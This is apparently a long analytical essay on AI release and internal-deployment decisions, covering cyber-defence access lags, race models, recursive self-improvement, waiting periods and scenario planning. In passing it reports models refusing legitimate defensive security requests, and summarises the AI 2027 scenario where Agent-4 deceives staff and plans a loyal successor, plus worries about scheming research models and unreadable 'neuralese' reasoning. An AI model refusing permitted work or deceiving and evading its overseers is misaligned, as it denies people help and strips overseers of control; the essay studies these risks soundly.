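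The argument holds even if the buffer is short, as long as people use it. But a developer chooses who gets to use it first. When about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview, Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools. According to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, the programme excluded most financial supervisors, some of whom had pressed for findings to circulate more widely.

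Defenders can have weaker tools than attackers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that leading models often refused requests from many defenders because the models can't always distinguish defensive work from an attack. Some researchers complain that they are at a disadvantage against criminals who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI and Anthropic have responded with access tiers that relax the safeguards for vetted users. OpenAI has also responded with a $1 billion programme that subsidises access for public agencies and essential services. But vetting takes time, and small organisations will probably get access last.

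The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and criticises Anthropic for withholding the details that would let others check. If he is right, the lag for finding flaws was close to zero from the start, and restricting Mythos mainly kept a useful tool from defenders. Anthropic agrees that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, but says they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting what they find.

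A head start can also make people feel safer than they are. A company might hear that defenders have found 135,000 flaws and put off its own updates, or a developer might treat the end of a planned six-month period as proof that the work is done. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) discusses the objection that talk of resilience makes a technology's spread seem inevitable and shifts responsibility to the people who have to adjust. That shift has partly happened already in open-source software, where AI companies find the flaws and volunteers have to deal with them. A developer could guard against both problems by basing the next stage on the share of serious flaws that users have closed, rather than on a date.

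### When rivals respond

The lag also depends on other developers' decisions. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several developers racing to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability level and chooses a level of care, *s*, between 0 and 1. Taking more care slows a developer down, so the one with the highest capability minus care wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A developer values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0, so *e* measures how much it minds losing.

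An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no developer can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose two developers both know that one leads the other by Δ. If the leader chooses care *s*, the follower can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to it, or it can cut its care to just below *s* − Δ and win, which is worth almost *s* − Δ. The follower gains by cutting care only if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. In equilibrium the leader therefore chooses care of Δ/*e*, or full care if its lead is at least *e*.

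| Lead | Leader's care if *e* = 0.5 | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% |

Suppose the lead is 0.2 and the leader delays to raise its care from 0.4 to 0.6. The follower now does better by overtaking with care just under 0.4 than by waiting, so the leader loses the race and the chance of disaster stays at about 60%. With a lead of 0.7, the leader can take every precaution without prompting the follower to overtake. It could also lose 0.2 of its lead to a delay that made nothing safer, and neither developer would change its care. If the lead were 0.4, losing the same amount would raise the chance of disaster from 20% to 60%.

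Reducing *e* helps as much as a longer lead does. If developers minded losing half as much, a lead of 0.2 would support care of 0.8. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that more developers can make the race more dangerous, and so can better knowledge of one another's capabilities, because a developer that doesn't know where it stands can't tell how much care it must give up to win. Public estimates of the lag provide that knowledge. They help defenders plan, but a follower can also use them to judge how close it is to the leader.

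The percentages shouldn't be taken literally. The model has one race and one winner, while AI companies release new systems every few months, can watch what the others do and lose customers after an accident. They can also agree to delay only if their rivals do, which the model doesn't allow. The model seems most useful for showing that a delay's effect on rivals depends on the size of the lead. Amodei estimates that the leading US companies are only a few months apart, so a long delay by one could well affect the others.

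Rivals' responses also affect the choice between narrow and wider access. If narrow access leads rivals to release their own models sooner with weak safeguards, the lag in the original example might be 5 months instead of 7. Defenders would then have 223 flaws left to repair, well over twice as many as under wider access. If rivals would have moved at the same speed anyway, the lag stays at 7 months and 122 flaws remain. A developer that forecasts the benefits of restricting access has to say which response it expects, and why.

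## Models of AI systems deployed to do AI research

The gap between developers also depends on what each does with a model before outsiders can use it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that a model's most valuable internal use is to do the work of AI researchers, who are scarce and expensive, and that this lets the leading company pull further ahead.

A decision about internal use can therefore change how fast later models arrive. Researchers' reliance on AI can shift within weeks. An OpenAI chart shows the median researcher's spending on coding agents rising from about $150 a day in early July 2026 to $600 by late August. Willison (2026) guesses that the jump came when employees got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, one decision about internal access roughly quadrupled that spending, though spending doesn't measure research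 progress.

### When the loop accelerates

In the *AI research loop*, AI systems help build their successors, which then contribute more to building the next generation. The loop is often called recursive self-improvement (RSI), though some people reserve that name for AI that needs no human help. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models the loop using algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when better methods halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. More efficient methods lead to more capable models, which add to the research effort and so improve the methods further.

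Whether this process accelerates without more people or chips depends on three numbers. Here they are in terms of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI models:

- *a* is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises after a 1% increase in research effort. It is low if good ideas get harder to find.
- *b* is the percentage by which research effort rises when models gain one point on the index.
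- *c* is the number of points that models gain from a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency.

The strength of the loop is *a* × *b* × *c*. If it is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even if the company adds no researchers or chips, but if it is below 1, progress slows down unless the company adds more.

Cunningham and colleagues put *c* at about 0.065 and calculate that *b* would have to be at least 15 for the loop to sustain itself, which implies that *a* is about 1. Their rough estimate of *b* since coding agents arrived is 9, which gives the loop a strength of about 0.6, though they think *b* has been rising.

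A loop of that strength can still speed up progress considerably. Suppose the company hires enough people to raise efficiency by 1%. The resulting better models add another 0.6%, the models after those add 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. With a strength of 0.5 the total is 2%, and with 0.9 it is 10%. A small error in *b* therefore causes a large error in the forecast when *b* is near 1. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the same researchers call the effect of capabilities on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

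The earlier *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* starts from AI that can fully automate AI research and guesses that software progress might then become ten times as fast. The model by Cunningham and colleagues gives full automation no special role. The loop can exceed 1 while people still do part of the work, and it can stay below 1 after AI does all of it if ideas become hard enough to find.

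### Compute, experiments and easy gains

Researchers test most ideas by training trial models, which takes a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, and final training runs took 10%. If AI came up with ideas ten times as fast but the company had enough chips to test only twice as many, research might go little more than twice as fast. The earlier presentation also lists the computing power that experiments need as a bottleneck, along with the time it takes to retrain models from scratch, but finds none of the bottlenecks decisive.

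No one knows how far extra ideas can make up for a shortage of chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare the teams' progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Training then needs 55% of the original computing power. Even if that step needed no computing power, training would still need 50%, so progress would stall until AI could improve the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that help with an apple harvest and pick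 the low-hanging fruit. Extrapolating from the robots' picking speed in the first week would overestimate the harvest.

### How much AI speeds up research now

In a report of 5 November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. It found that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* gives METR's estimate that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause.

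The *Takeoff speeds* presentation guesses that software produced about half of recent AI progress. If so, and if computing power kept contributing at its old rate, software progress must have become almost three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to nearly double.

In September, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its rate of progress attributable to AI. METR's estimate, which used newer data, doesn't imply a doubling from AI either. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model gave a speed-up of 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. Outsiders who track only public models would therefore have seen less of the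 acceleration.

Other measurements give very different numbers because they measure different things:

| Measurement at Anthropic | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in test scores | 1.9 times the earlier rate | How fast models improve at well-specified tasks |
| Automation index | 26% in August 2026, under 1% in February | The share of AI research that Claude leads under human supervision |
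| Code merged per day | 8 times the 2021–2024 level | How much code staff add to the company's software |
| Staff polls | About 12 times as productive | What employees believe AI does for their own work |

The automation index, which Anthropic published in September based on ratings by its own models, measures who leads the work. If the work that Claude leads had taken up 26% of researchers' time and now took none, research would go only 1.35 times as fast as before. The true effect could be larger, because AI also assists with work that people lead. It could also be smaller, if Claude mainly leads tasks that weren't holding up research.

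The figure for code comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from it that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. Demirer and colleagues found that software releases grew far less than code did, which is a reason to doubt Kwa's conclusion. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, since employees answered them quickly on Slack, and a more productive employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

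There is less evidence that AI can do important research alone. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had made the training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, and METR estimates that each further 1% improvement costs about $2,500 of human work. Six AI models started from an already highly optimised version, with budgets of up to $10,000, and made only small contributions. Most of the easy improvements had already been made, so the test may understate what the models could do on a newer problem. But the result fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI mostly assists people.

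METR's estimate also has weaknesses. METR itself judges that the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may be where AI improves fastest, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR as saying that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster. That is a real danger, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping its methods secret.

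### A wait inside the loop

In his 30 November essay, Amodei proposed a legal waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait for each model that advances the frontier. Such a wait postpones the new model's effect on research without making the model weaker.

Suppose a developer needs 6 months to build its first generation of models, and each later generation takes two-thirds as long as the one before because the newest model speeds up the work. Six generations take 16.4 months without pauses, 19.4 months if all work stops for half a month in each generation, and 28.4 months if it stops for two months in each. A pause of fixed length delays later generations proportionally more because they are shorter. The half-month pause adds 8% to the first generation but 63%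 to the sixth, which would otherwise take only 0.8 months.

These totals overstate the delay because older models keep working during the wait. The previous model works at two-thirds of the newest one's speed, so a half-month wait delays research by only a sixth of a month.

| Wait per generation | Total if all work stops | Total if the older model carries on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.4 months | 16.4 months |
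| Half a month | 19.4 months | 17.4 months |
| Two months | 28.4 months | 20.1 months |

With the two-month wait and the older model at work, the developer finishes its fifth generation before it may use its fourth.

If the example continued forever without a wait, infinitely many generations would fit into 18 months. No real company could do that, but the arithmetic shows why Amodei calls the wait "a control rod". If research stops completely for half a month each generation, there can be at most two generations a month. That limit no longer applies if older models keep doing research during the wait, but progress still can't become infinite in 18 months, because no research can use a model less than half a month old.

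Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get similar results from a much more detailed model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) A 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days in that model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses the group's modelling to estimate the effect on two earlier milestones:

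| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty, and their agreement adds little confidence because both sets of estimates rely on the same group's modelling. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer to anchor the model by taking the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, subtracting 1, and extrapolating how often the remainder doubles, so a rise from 1.5 to 2 counts as one doubling. The projected delays therefore depend partly on productivity figures like Anthropic's, which are hard to interpret.

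Lifland also estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining its next model postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the true delay is slightly longer. The company's other research continues during the pause, which happens once, whereas a waiting period applies to every generation. Amodei, whom Lotz quotes, calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are so close together. Both can be right, since Amodei compares the delay with Anthropic's lead over its rivals, while Lifland estimates how much it changes when anyone will have dangerous AI.

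### The dispute over 14 days

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that 14 days is hopelessly short. Even if six more generations separate today's models from ones that Anthropic can't stop, and all progress halts during each wait, the total delay is 84 days. In the invented example, the delay is only about a month if older models keep working during the waits. He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do, because he thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever others do.

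Amodei answers that even a short wait prevents a new model from starting work on its successor immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He thinks stopping altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

Lifland takes a position between them. He welcomes the wait, partly as practice for a longer one, but would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research. He thinks learning how to make superintelligent AI safe will take many years, much longer than the US lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei seems to expect that a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small. Much of the disagreement over 14 or 90 days comes from these different views on how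 much time safety research needs.

The effect of the wait depends as much on which improvements trigger it as on how many days it lasts. Lifland's estimates assume that it applies to every incremental improvement, an assumption he calls generous. Amodei's proposed law covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a developer that improved its model in many small steps might rarely have to wait.

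Häggström's sum and the projected delays also leave out what a developer can learn during a delay. Stix and colleagues worry that a company might unknowingly let a *scheming* model, one that covertly pursues its own goals, do its AI research. Such a model could then influence its successors. If two weeks of testing exposed it, the testing would be worth far more than two weeks of delay.

### From release to revenue to computing power

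In a second loop, better models earn more revenue from customers, which pays for more chips, which help to build better models. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to be slower than the research loop, but in their model the strengths of the two loops are added together. If the research loop has a strength of 0.6 and the paths through revenue add 0.5, progress accelerates by itself, although neither would be enough alone.

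Withholding a model from the public weakens the revenue loop. Suppose a company holds back a model for three months that would have earned $2 billion a month, half of which it would have spent on chips. It then has $3 billion less to spend on them. If it would otherwise have had chips worth $60 billion, its stock of chips is 5% smaller. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. A 5% shortfall sets a company growing at that rate back by about two weeks.

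Even that may be too much, because AI companies fund most of their spending with investors' money. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public on 19 November. WPXI reports that its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the training delay. One day's price is weak evidence, but investors apparently didn't immediately punish the company for its caution. They might react differently if they thought it would never sell its best models.

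Withholding a model can also speed up the research loop, because it frees chips that would have served customers for experiments, while the company's researchers can still use the model. A pause that covers only public releases could therefore speed up progress inside the company. Stix and colleagues expect that companies may increasingly cut back external deployment to gain a competitive advantage.

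## Building scenarios around deployment decisions

Holding a model back could slow AI research or speed it up, depending on how investors, customers and rival developers respond. The developer can't know their responses when it decides, but it can work out what each release plan would lead to under several possible responses and check whether one plan does well under most of them.

Such an exercise produces projections, which *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* (Runge, Shea and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes from forecasts. A forecast gives the probability of an outcome and accounts for the forecaster's uncertainty about policy and behaviour. A *projection* is a quantitative statement of what follows if a scenario's assumptions hold, and it leaves open how likely they are to hold. For example, "There is a 30% chance of more than 500 break-ins next year" is a forecast, while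 "If the developer releases the model in March and no rival follows before September, there will be 300 to 600 break-ins" is a projection. A rival's launch in April wouldn't prove the projection wrong, because one of its assumptions would no longer hold.

A scenario story describes one course of events in order, including the choices people make and how others react. It can show how one event might lead to the next without using probabilities or calculations.

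### From a decision to a set of scenarios

Runge and colleagues design scenarios the way a scientist designs an experiment, with each scenario as a treatment. For a developer that has given its model to 20 partner firms, the procedure might go like this:

1. Choose the decision and the people who will make it. Here the developer must decide whether to open the model to everyone in March. The choice of audience matters because one organisation's decision is another's uncertainty. A health agency decides whether to recommend a vaccine, while a hospital has to guess what the agency will do.
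2. Cross the options with the uncertainties outside the decision-maker's control. Two release plans and two speeds of rival progress make four scenarios. With three such uncertainties there would be 16, so the developer should keep the ones most likely to change its decision.
3. Specify each scenario closely enough to check later. "Rivals are fast" is too vague. "By 1 June, another company offers the public a model that matches ours on a named security test" can be checked. The developer also has to fix the outcome it will measure, the period, and whatever stays the same in every scenario, such as the safeguards.
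4. Project the outcome of each scenario, ideally with several models from different teams.
5. Compare the plans under each set of conditions.

Pairing the simulations in the fourth step makes the difference between the plans easier to see. Suppose random waves of attacks change the number of break-ins by 100 from one run to the next, while the choice of plan changes it by 20. If both plans face the same simulated wave, most of the random variation cancels out.

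Runge and colleagues consider this design, which crosses decisions with uncertainties, the most important one for decision-makers because it shows whether the best option depends on the uncertainty. If one plan is better whether rivals are fast or slow, the developer can choose it without settling how fast rivals are. In the six rounds of US COVID-19 projections that used the design, the uncertainty never changed which intervention came out best, and Runge and colleagues wondered whether they had studied the right uncertainties.

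### When the plan changes the odds

Suppose the developer projects these losses, counting the harm that its plan causes or fails to prevent:

| Plan | Slow rivals | Fast rivals | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow release | 20 | 35 | 27.5 |
| Broad release | 40 | 15 | 27.5 |

If rivals are slow, a broad release gives attackers tools they would otherwise lack for some time. If rivals are fast, attackers get such tools anyway, and a narrow release leaves most defenders without them.

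If rivals are equally likely to be slow or fast, the plans have the same average loss. If the developer could learn the rivals' speed before deciding, it would choose narrow release for slow rivals and broad release for fast ones, and its average loss would fall to 17.5. Learning their speed is therefore worth up to 10.

But the even odds may not apply to both plans. A narrow release leaves customers waiting, and rivals may hurry to win them. If that raises the chance of fast rivals to 80%, the average loss from a narrow release is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 35 = 32. The average loss from a broad release is still 27.5 if its odds stay even, so broad release is now clearly better.

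A planning team that writes its scenarios first and agrees on a probability for each can easily make the mistake of applying those probabilities to every plan. Runge and colleagues explain that weighting a suitable set of scenarios by their likelihood turns projections into a forecast. When a decision in the scenarios influences the other conditions, each option needs its own weights. Those weights must also be interventional, meaning that they give the probability of each scenario if that option were imposed. Developers may tend to choose narrow release when rivals are already close behind, so close rivals may accompany narrow release without being caused by it.

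### When people dispute the probabilities

The developer's staff may agree on the losses but not on the odds. *Robust decision making* lets them plan without agreeing on the odds. Analysts run each plan through many combinations of assumptions, look for the conditions under which it does badly, then change the plan or add a better one. RAND's study of automated vehicles took a similar approach with its 500 scenarios.

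*Regret*, a common measure of robustness, is a plan's loss minus the lowest loss any plan would have under the same conditions. Suppose the developer adds a third plan, a staged release with a loss of 30 if rivals are slow and 26 if they are fast.

| Plan | Regret if rivals are slow | Regret if rivals are fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow release | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Broad release | 20 | 0 | 20 |
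| Staged release | 10 | 11 | 11 |

If the odds are the same under every plan, staged release never has the lowest average loss, whatever those odds are. Even at 50-50 odds, its average loss is 28, slightly higher than the others. But staged release can lose at most 11 more than the best choice, while either of the other plans can lose 20 more, so people who disagree about rivals might reasonably settle on it.

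The compromise is a poor choice if somebody has good evidence about the odds. With a 90% chance of fast rivals, staged release averages 26.4, compared with 17.5 for broad release. The largest regret also depends heavily on which scenarios the analysts include, so a far-fetched one can determine the choice. Regret seems most useful when the dispute is wide and no evidence will settle it before the decision. Otherwise, it's simpler to tell the staff that the choice between narrow and broad release depends on whether the chance of fast rivals is above 50%, so they can concentrate on that question.

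Calculating regret doesn't avoid the problem of odds that depend on the plan. The regret of 20 for narrow release assumes that rivals would have been fast under a broad release too. To avoid that assumption, the developer can define its scenarios by how rivals respond:

| How rivals respond | Loss, narrow release | Loss, broad release |
|---|---|---|
| Slow under either plan | 20 | 40 |
| Fast under either plan | 35 | 15 |
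| Fast only after a narrow release | 35 | 40 |
| Fast only after a broad release | 20 | 15 |

In the third row, a developer that chose narrow release has nothing to regret, even though its rivals sped up. Broad release would have kept them slow, but the loss would have been 40. The developer doesn't control which row it is in, so one set of probabilities for the rows now works for both plans. Those probabilities are hard to estimate because the developer only sees how rivals respond to the plan it chose.

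Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend this general approach for governments in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mainly by language models under human direction. They argue that officials who know an event is 20% likely still know little about whether a given action would change that, so forecasters should answer conditional questions. They also want plans to include triggers for reassessment, such as AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Triggers, like scenarios, need precise definitions. For example, Anthropic's automation index could reach 50% much earlier or later than an index that counted the work differently.

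### AI 2027 as a branching scenario

The best-known scenario about AI deployment is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its authors include former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecaster Eli Lifland and blogger Scott Alexander. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the group saw no good scenarios that tried to follow events all the way through.

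The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. In late 2027, staff find evidence that the newest system, Agent-4, is deceiving them and planning to make its successor loyal to itself. With China only months behind, a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4 after some quick fixes. Agent-4 builds a successor that shares its aims, and the AIs eventually kill nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, investigates it and shuts it down. OpenBrain brings in outside safety researchers and returns to models whose reasoning people can read. The researchers make later systems safe, but a small group of people ends up with enormous power. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander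 calls the likely society after successful alignment "technofeudalism".

The committee is deciding on internal deployment, the same kind of decision that Amodei's proposed waiting period would delay. But the two endings differ in more than the decision. The race ending also assumes that quick fixes fail, and the slowdown ending assumes that a few months of careful work succeed. Crossing the decision with the difficulty of the problem gives four cases:

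| | Safety problem is easy | Safety problem is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Keep using the system | Quick fixes work | Quick fixes fail, as in the race ending |
| Slow down | Careful work succeeds, perhaps with time to spare | Careful work may succeed, as in the slowdown ending, or run out of time |

Comparing only the two published endings could lead a reader to overstate the slowdown's effect by crediting it with the whole difference between survival and extinction. The effect would be smaller if the months gained weren't enough, or if the company would have been safe without them. A fuller comparison would also include the possibility that slowing down let China overtake.

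The authors wrote the story one period at a time, each time asking what would happen next. They used trend extrapolations, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They finished the race ending first, then wrote the other ending to show a more hopeful outcome. They also asked AI researchers how much faster they could work with many AI helpers but no extra computing power. According to *ai 2027*, a page on an unofficial wiki about Alexander's blog, most said their work would go somewhat faster, and the authors let such gains compound into a takeoff of about a year.

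Working through a scenario step by step can raise questions that are easy to miss in a general argument, such as who has the authority to shut a system down. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), the AI Futures Project asks people with policy proposals to test them in concrete scenarios for similar reasons. But each added detail makes the scenario less likely. If it requires ten events, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all ten is about 11%.

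The date in the title caused further confusion. Alexander describes the story as about an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that he thought events would probably go more slowly. Kokotajlo moved his median date for the rapid acceleration from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing, but he still thought 2027 was the most likely single year.

### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

The AI Futures Project also publishes numerical forecasts. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted the full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. In August 2026 the group moved its dates slightly earlier and admitted that it had been unclear about what it was forecasting. Its supplementary materials implied that the dates allowed for government intervention and other non-technical delays, but some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed no such delays. From then on, all the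 forecasts would be conditional on progress as fast as is technically feasible.

Suppose the chance of reaching a milestone in 2027 is 60% if nobody deliberately slows down and 10% if somebody does. If a slowdown is 40% likely, the overall chance is 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10% = 40%. The forecasters then publish, governments become alarmed, and a slowdown becomes 80% likely. The overall chance falls to 20%, but the 60% and 10% estimates are as correct as before. The forecasters can therefore warn people without making these conditional estimates out of date.

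In exchange, it no longer forecasts when the milestones will actually happen. A school planning its courses or an investor pricing a data centre needs the 40% or the 20%, and must estimate the slowdown itself to get it. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary on the group's later forecasts, thezvi notes that the dates move back if AI companies or governments act together.

The condition also makes the forecasts harder to test. If the milestone hasn't arrived by 2028 and companies have paused several times, the forecasters can say that the condition wasn't met, while sceptics can say the technology was never that close. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 had already slowed progress below what was technically feasible. Forecasters could address this problem by publishing in advance how much each kind of slowdown should change the date, much as Lifland estimated how little Anthropic's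 training delay matters.

The August version of the model makes that easier. It explicitly simulates the training of the leading AI system, which the group says lets it predict the effects of policies that reduce the computing power available for AI development. With such a model, forecasters can publish a date for each policy under discussion as well as one for full-speed development. Full speed is a useful baseline, but most people using the forecasts have other options to consider.

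On 10 November, after METR reported on the speed of Anthropic's progress, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates sharply forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, meaning one for which a company would give up even the world's best human researchers. This forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", a slightly different condition that leaves room for small pauses but doesn't define "substantial".

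One of their methods reweights scenarios as evidence comes in. Their model simulates thousands of futures, and they kept those in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November, as METR's estimate implies. The median arrival date in these futures was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up in May by a factor of only 1.2, the dates were later. The simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

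The February date deserves less trust than the others. Even the group's most aggressive version of the model had given such a large speed-up less than a 4% chance, so the method relies on a few unusual futures from a model whose forecast had just missed badly. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason and reached no firm conclusion. thezvi puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but argues that, whatever the exact figure, a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would leave, or if it has no fallback should things take longer.

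### What role-playing exercises add

A person writing a scenario story has to imagine everyone's reactions, whereas in a role-playing exercise the participants supply them. They act as company executives, ministers or safety researchers, and each round their decisions change the situation that the others face. Runge and colleagues note that such exercises need more complex designs, with branches that respond to what the players do.

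*Intelligence Rising* is a game in which teams representing AI companies and governments compete and negotiate as AI grows more powerful. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes an early version after 30 events and proposes using such games to find critical decision points and gaps in research. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on the experience of people who had run 43 games over four years. They found that races between the teams were destabilising and that company and national interests were hard to reconcile. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them hold. Cybersecurity mattered greatly, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

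These findings come from the organisers' own observations of a game they designed. If its rules reward the first team to reach a powerful technology, players will race, and the rules shape that race as much as the players do. Participants are often already interested in AI policy. They risk no money, votes or lives, and a few hours of play represent years.

How often something happens in a game describes only that game and its players. If players broke an agreement in 30 of 43 games, that wouldn't mean governments have a 70% chance of breaking one, and running more games would only make the frequency more precise. But a single game can expose a weakness in a plan. If a team playing a rival developer responds to a narrow release by publishing its own model's weights, the developer planning the release may learn of a reaction it had overlooked. It can then add that reaction to its scenarios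 and look elsewhere for evidence of how likely it is.

A developer could learn more by running the same game over several sessions and randomly assigning each session a narrow or a broad release. Differences between the two sets of sessions would show how the decision affects play. They would be a reason to examine the decision's effect in the real world, but would not measure that effect.

### Can a scenario bring itself about?

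Some people worry that a vivid story like *AI 2027* makes its own bad ending more likely. Officials who read about a close race with China may decide they have to win it, and companies may use the story to justify hurrying. In the race model described earlier, this amounts to raising *e*, which is how much a developer minds losing. With a lead of 0.2, raising *e* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the leader's care from 0.4 to 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 75%.

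The authors hope for the opposite effect, that the story will be self-negating. Early on, OpenBrain lets its AI reason in "neuralese", streams of numbers that people can't read. The wiki page quotes Alexander as hoping that real researchers who consider doing this will think, "isn't this the decision that doomed humanity in that AI 2027 thing?"

Both effects are plausible, though nobody has measured which is larger. They may work on different readers. A researcher who can refuse to build neuralese can act on the warning directly. An official who believes that a rival will build it anyway may only feel more pressure to hurry. However, in the race ending, the winner is destroyed along with everyone else, which is an argument against racing.

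A separate worry is that AI models trained on stories about treacherous AI may learn to behave treacherously. The AI Futures Project rejected this in its 2025 post *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. Developers could test the idea by training similar models with and without such stories and comparing their behaviour, which is much easier than testing a story's effect on governments.

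In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a scenario with the opposite purpose, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it calls a recommendation and not a prediction. In it, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. If the governments did follow such a plan, the scenario would have helped bring about what it describes, as the group intends. That outcome would not show whether superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the plan.

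## Checking forecasts when only one decision is carried out

A warning that a developer heeds can look like a false alarm, as in the February break-in case. Suppose two forecasters both predict 5 incidents if the developer holds a model back, but one predicts 80 if the developer releases it and the other predicts 8. If the developer holds it back and counts 5 incidents, both forecasters were right about that decision, but nobody will find out whose release forecast was right.

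Scoring only the forecasts that can be checked is misleading, because the release decision determines which ones those are. Suppose ten models would each cause 30 incidents if released. Forecasters predict 20 for five of them and 40 for the other five, so they are right on average. The developer releases only the models with forecasts below 30. All five of those forecasts are 10 too low, so the forecasters look too optimistic. The developer never discovers that the other five were too high.

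### Lessons from the COVID-19 projections

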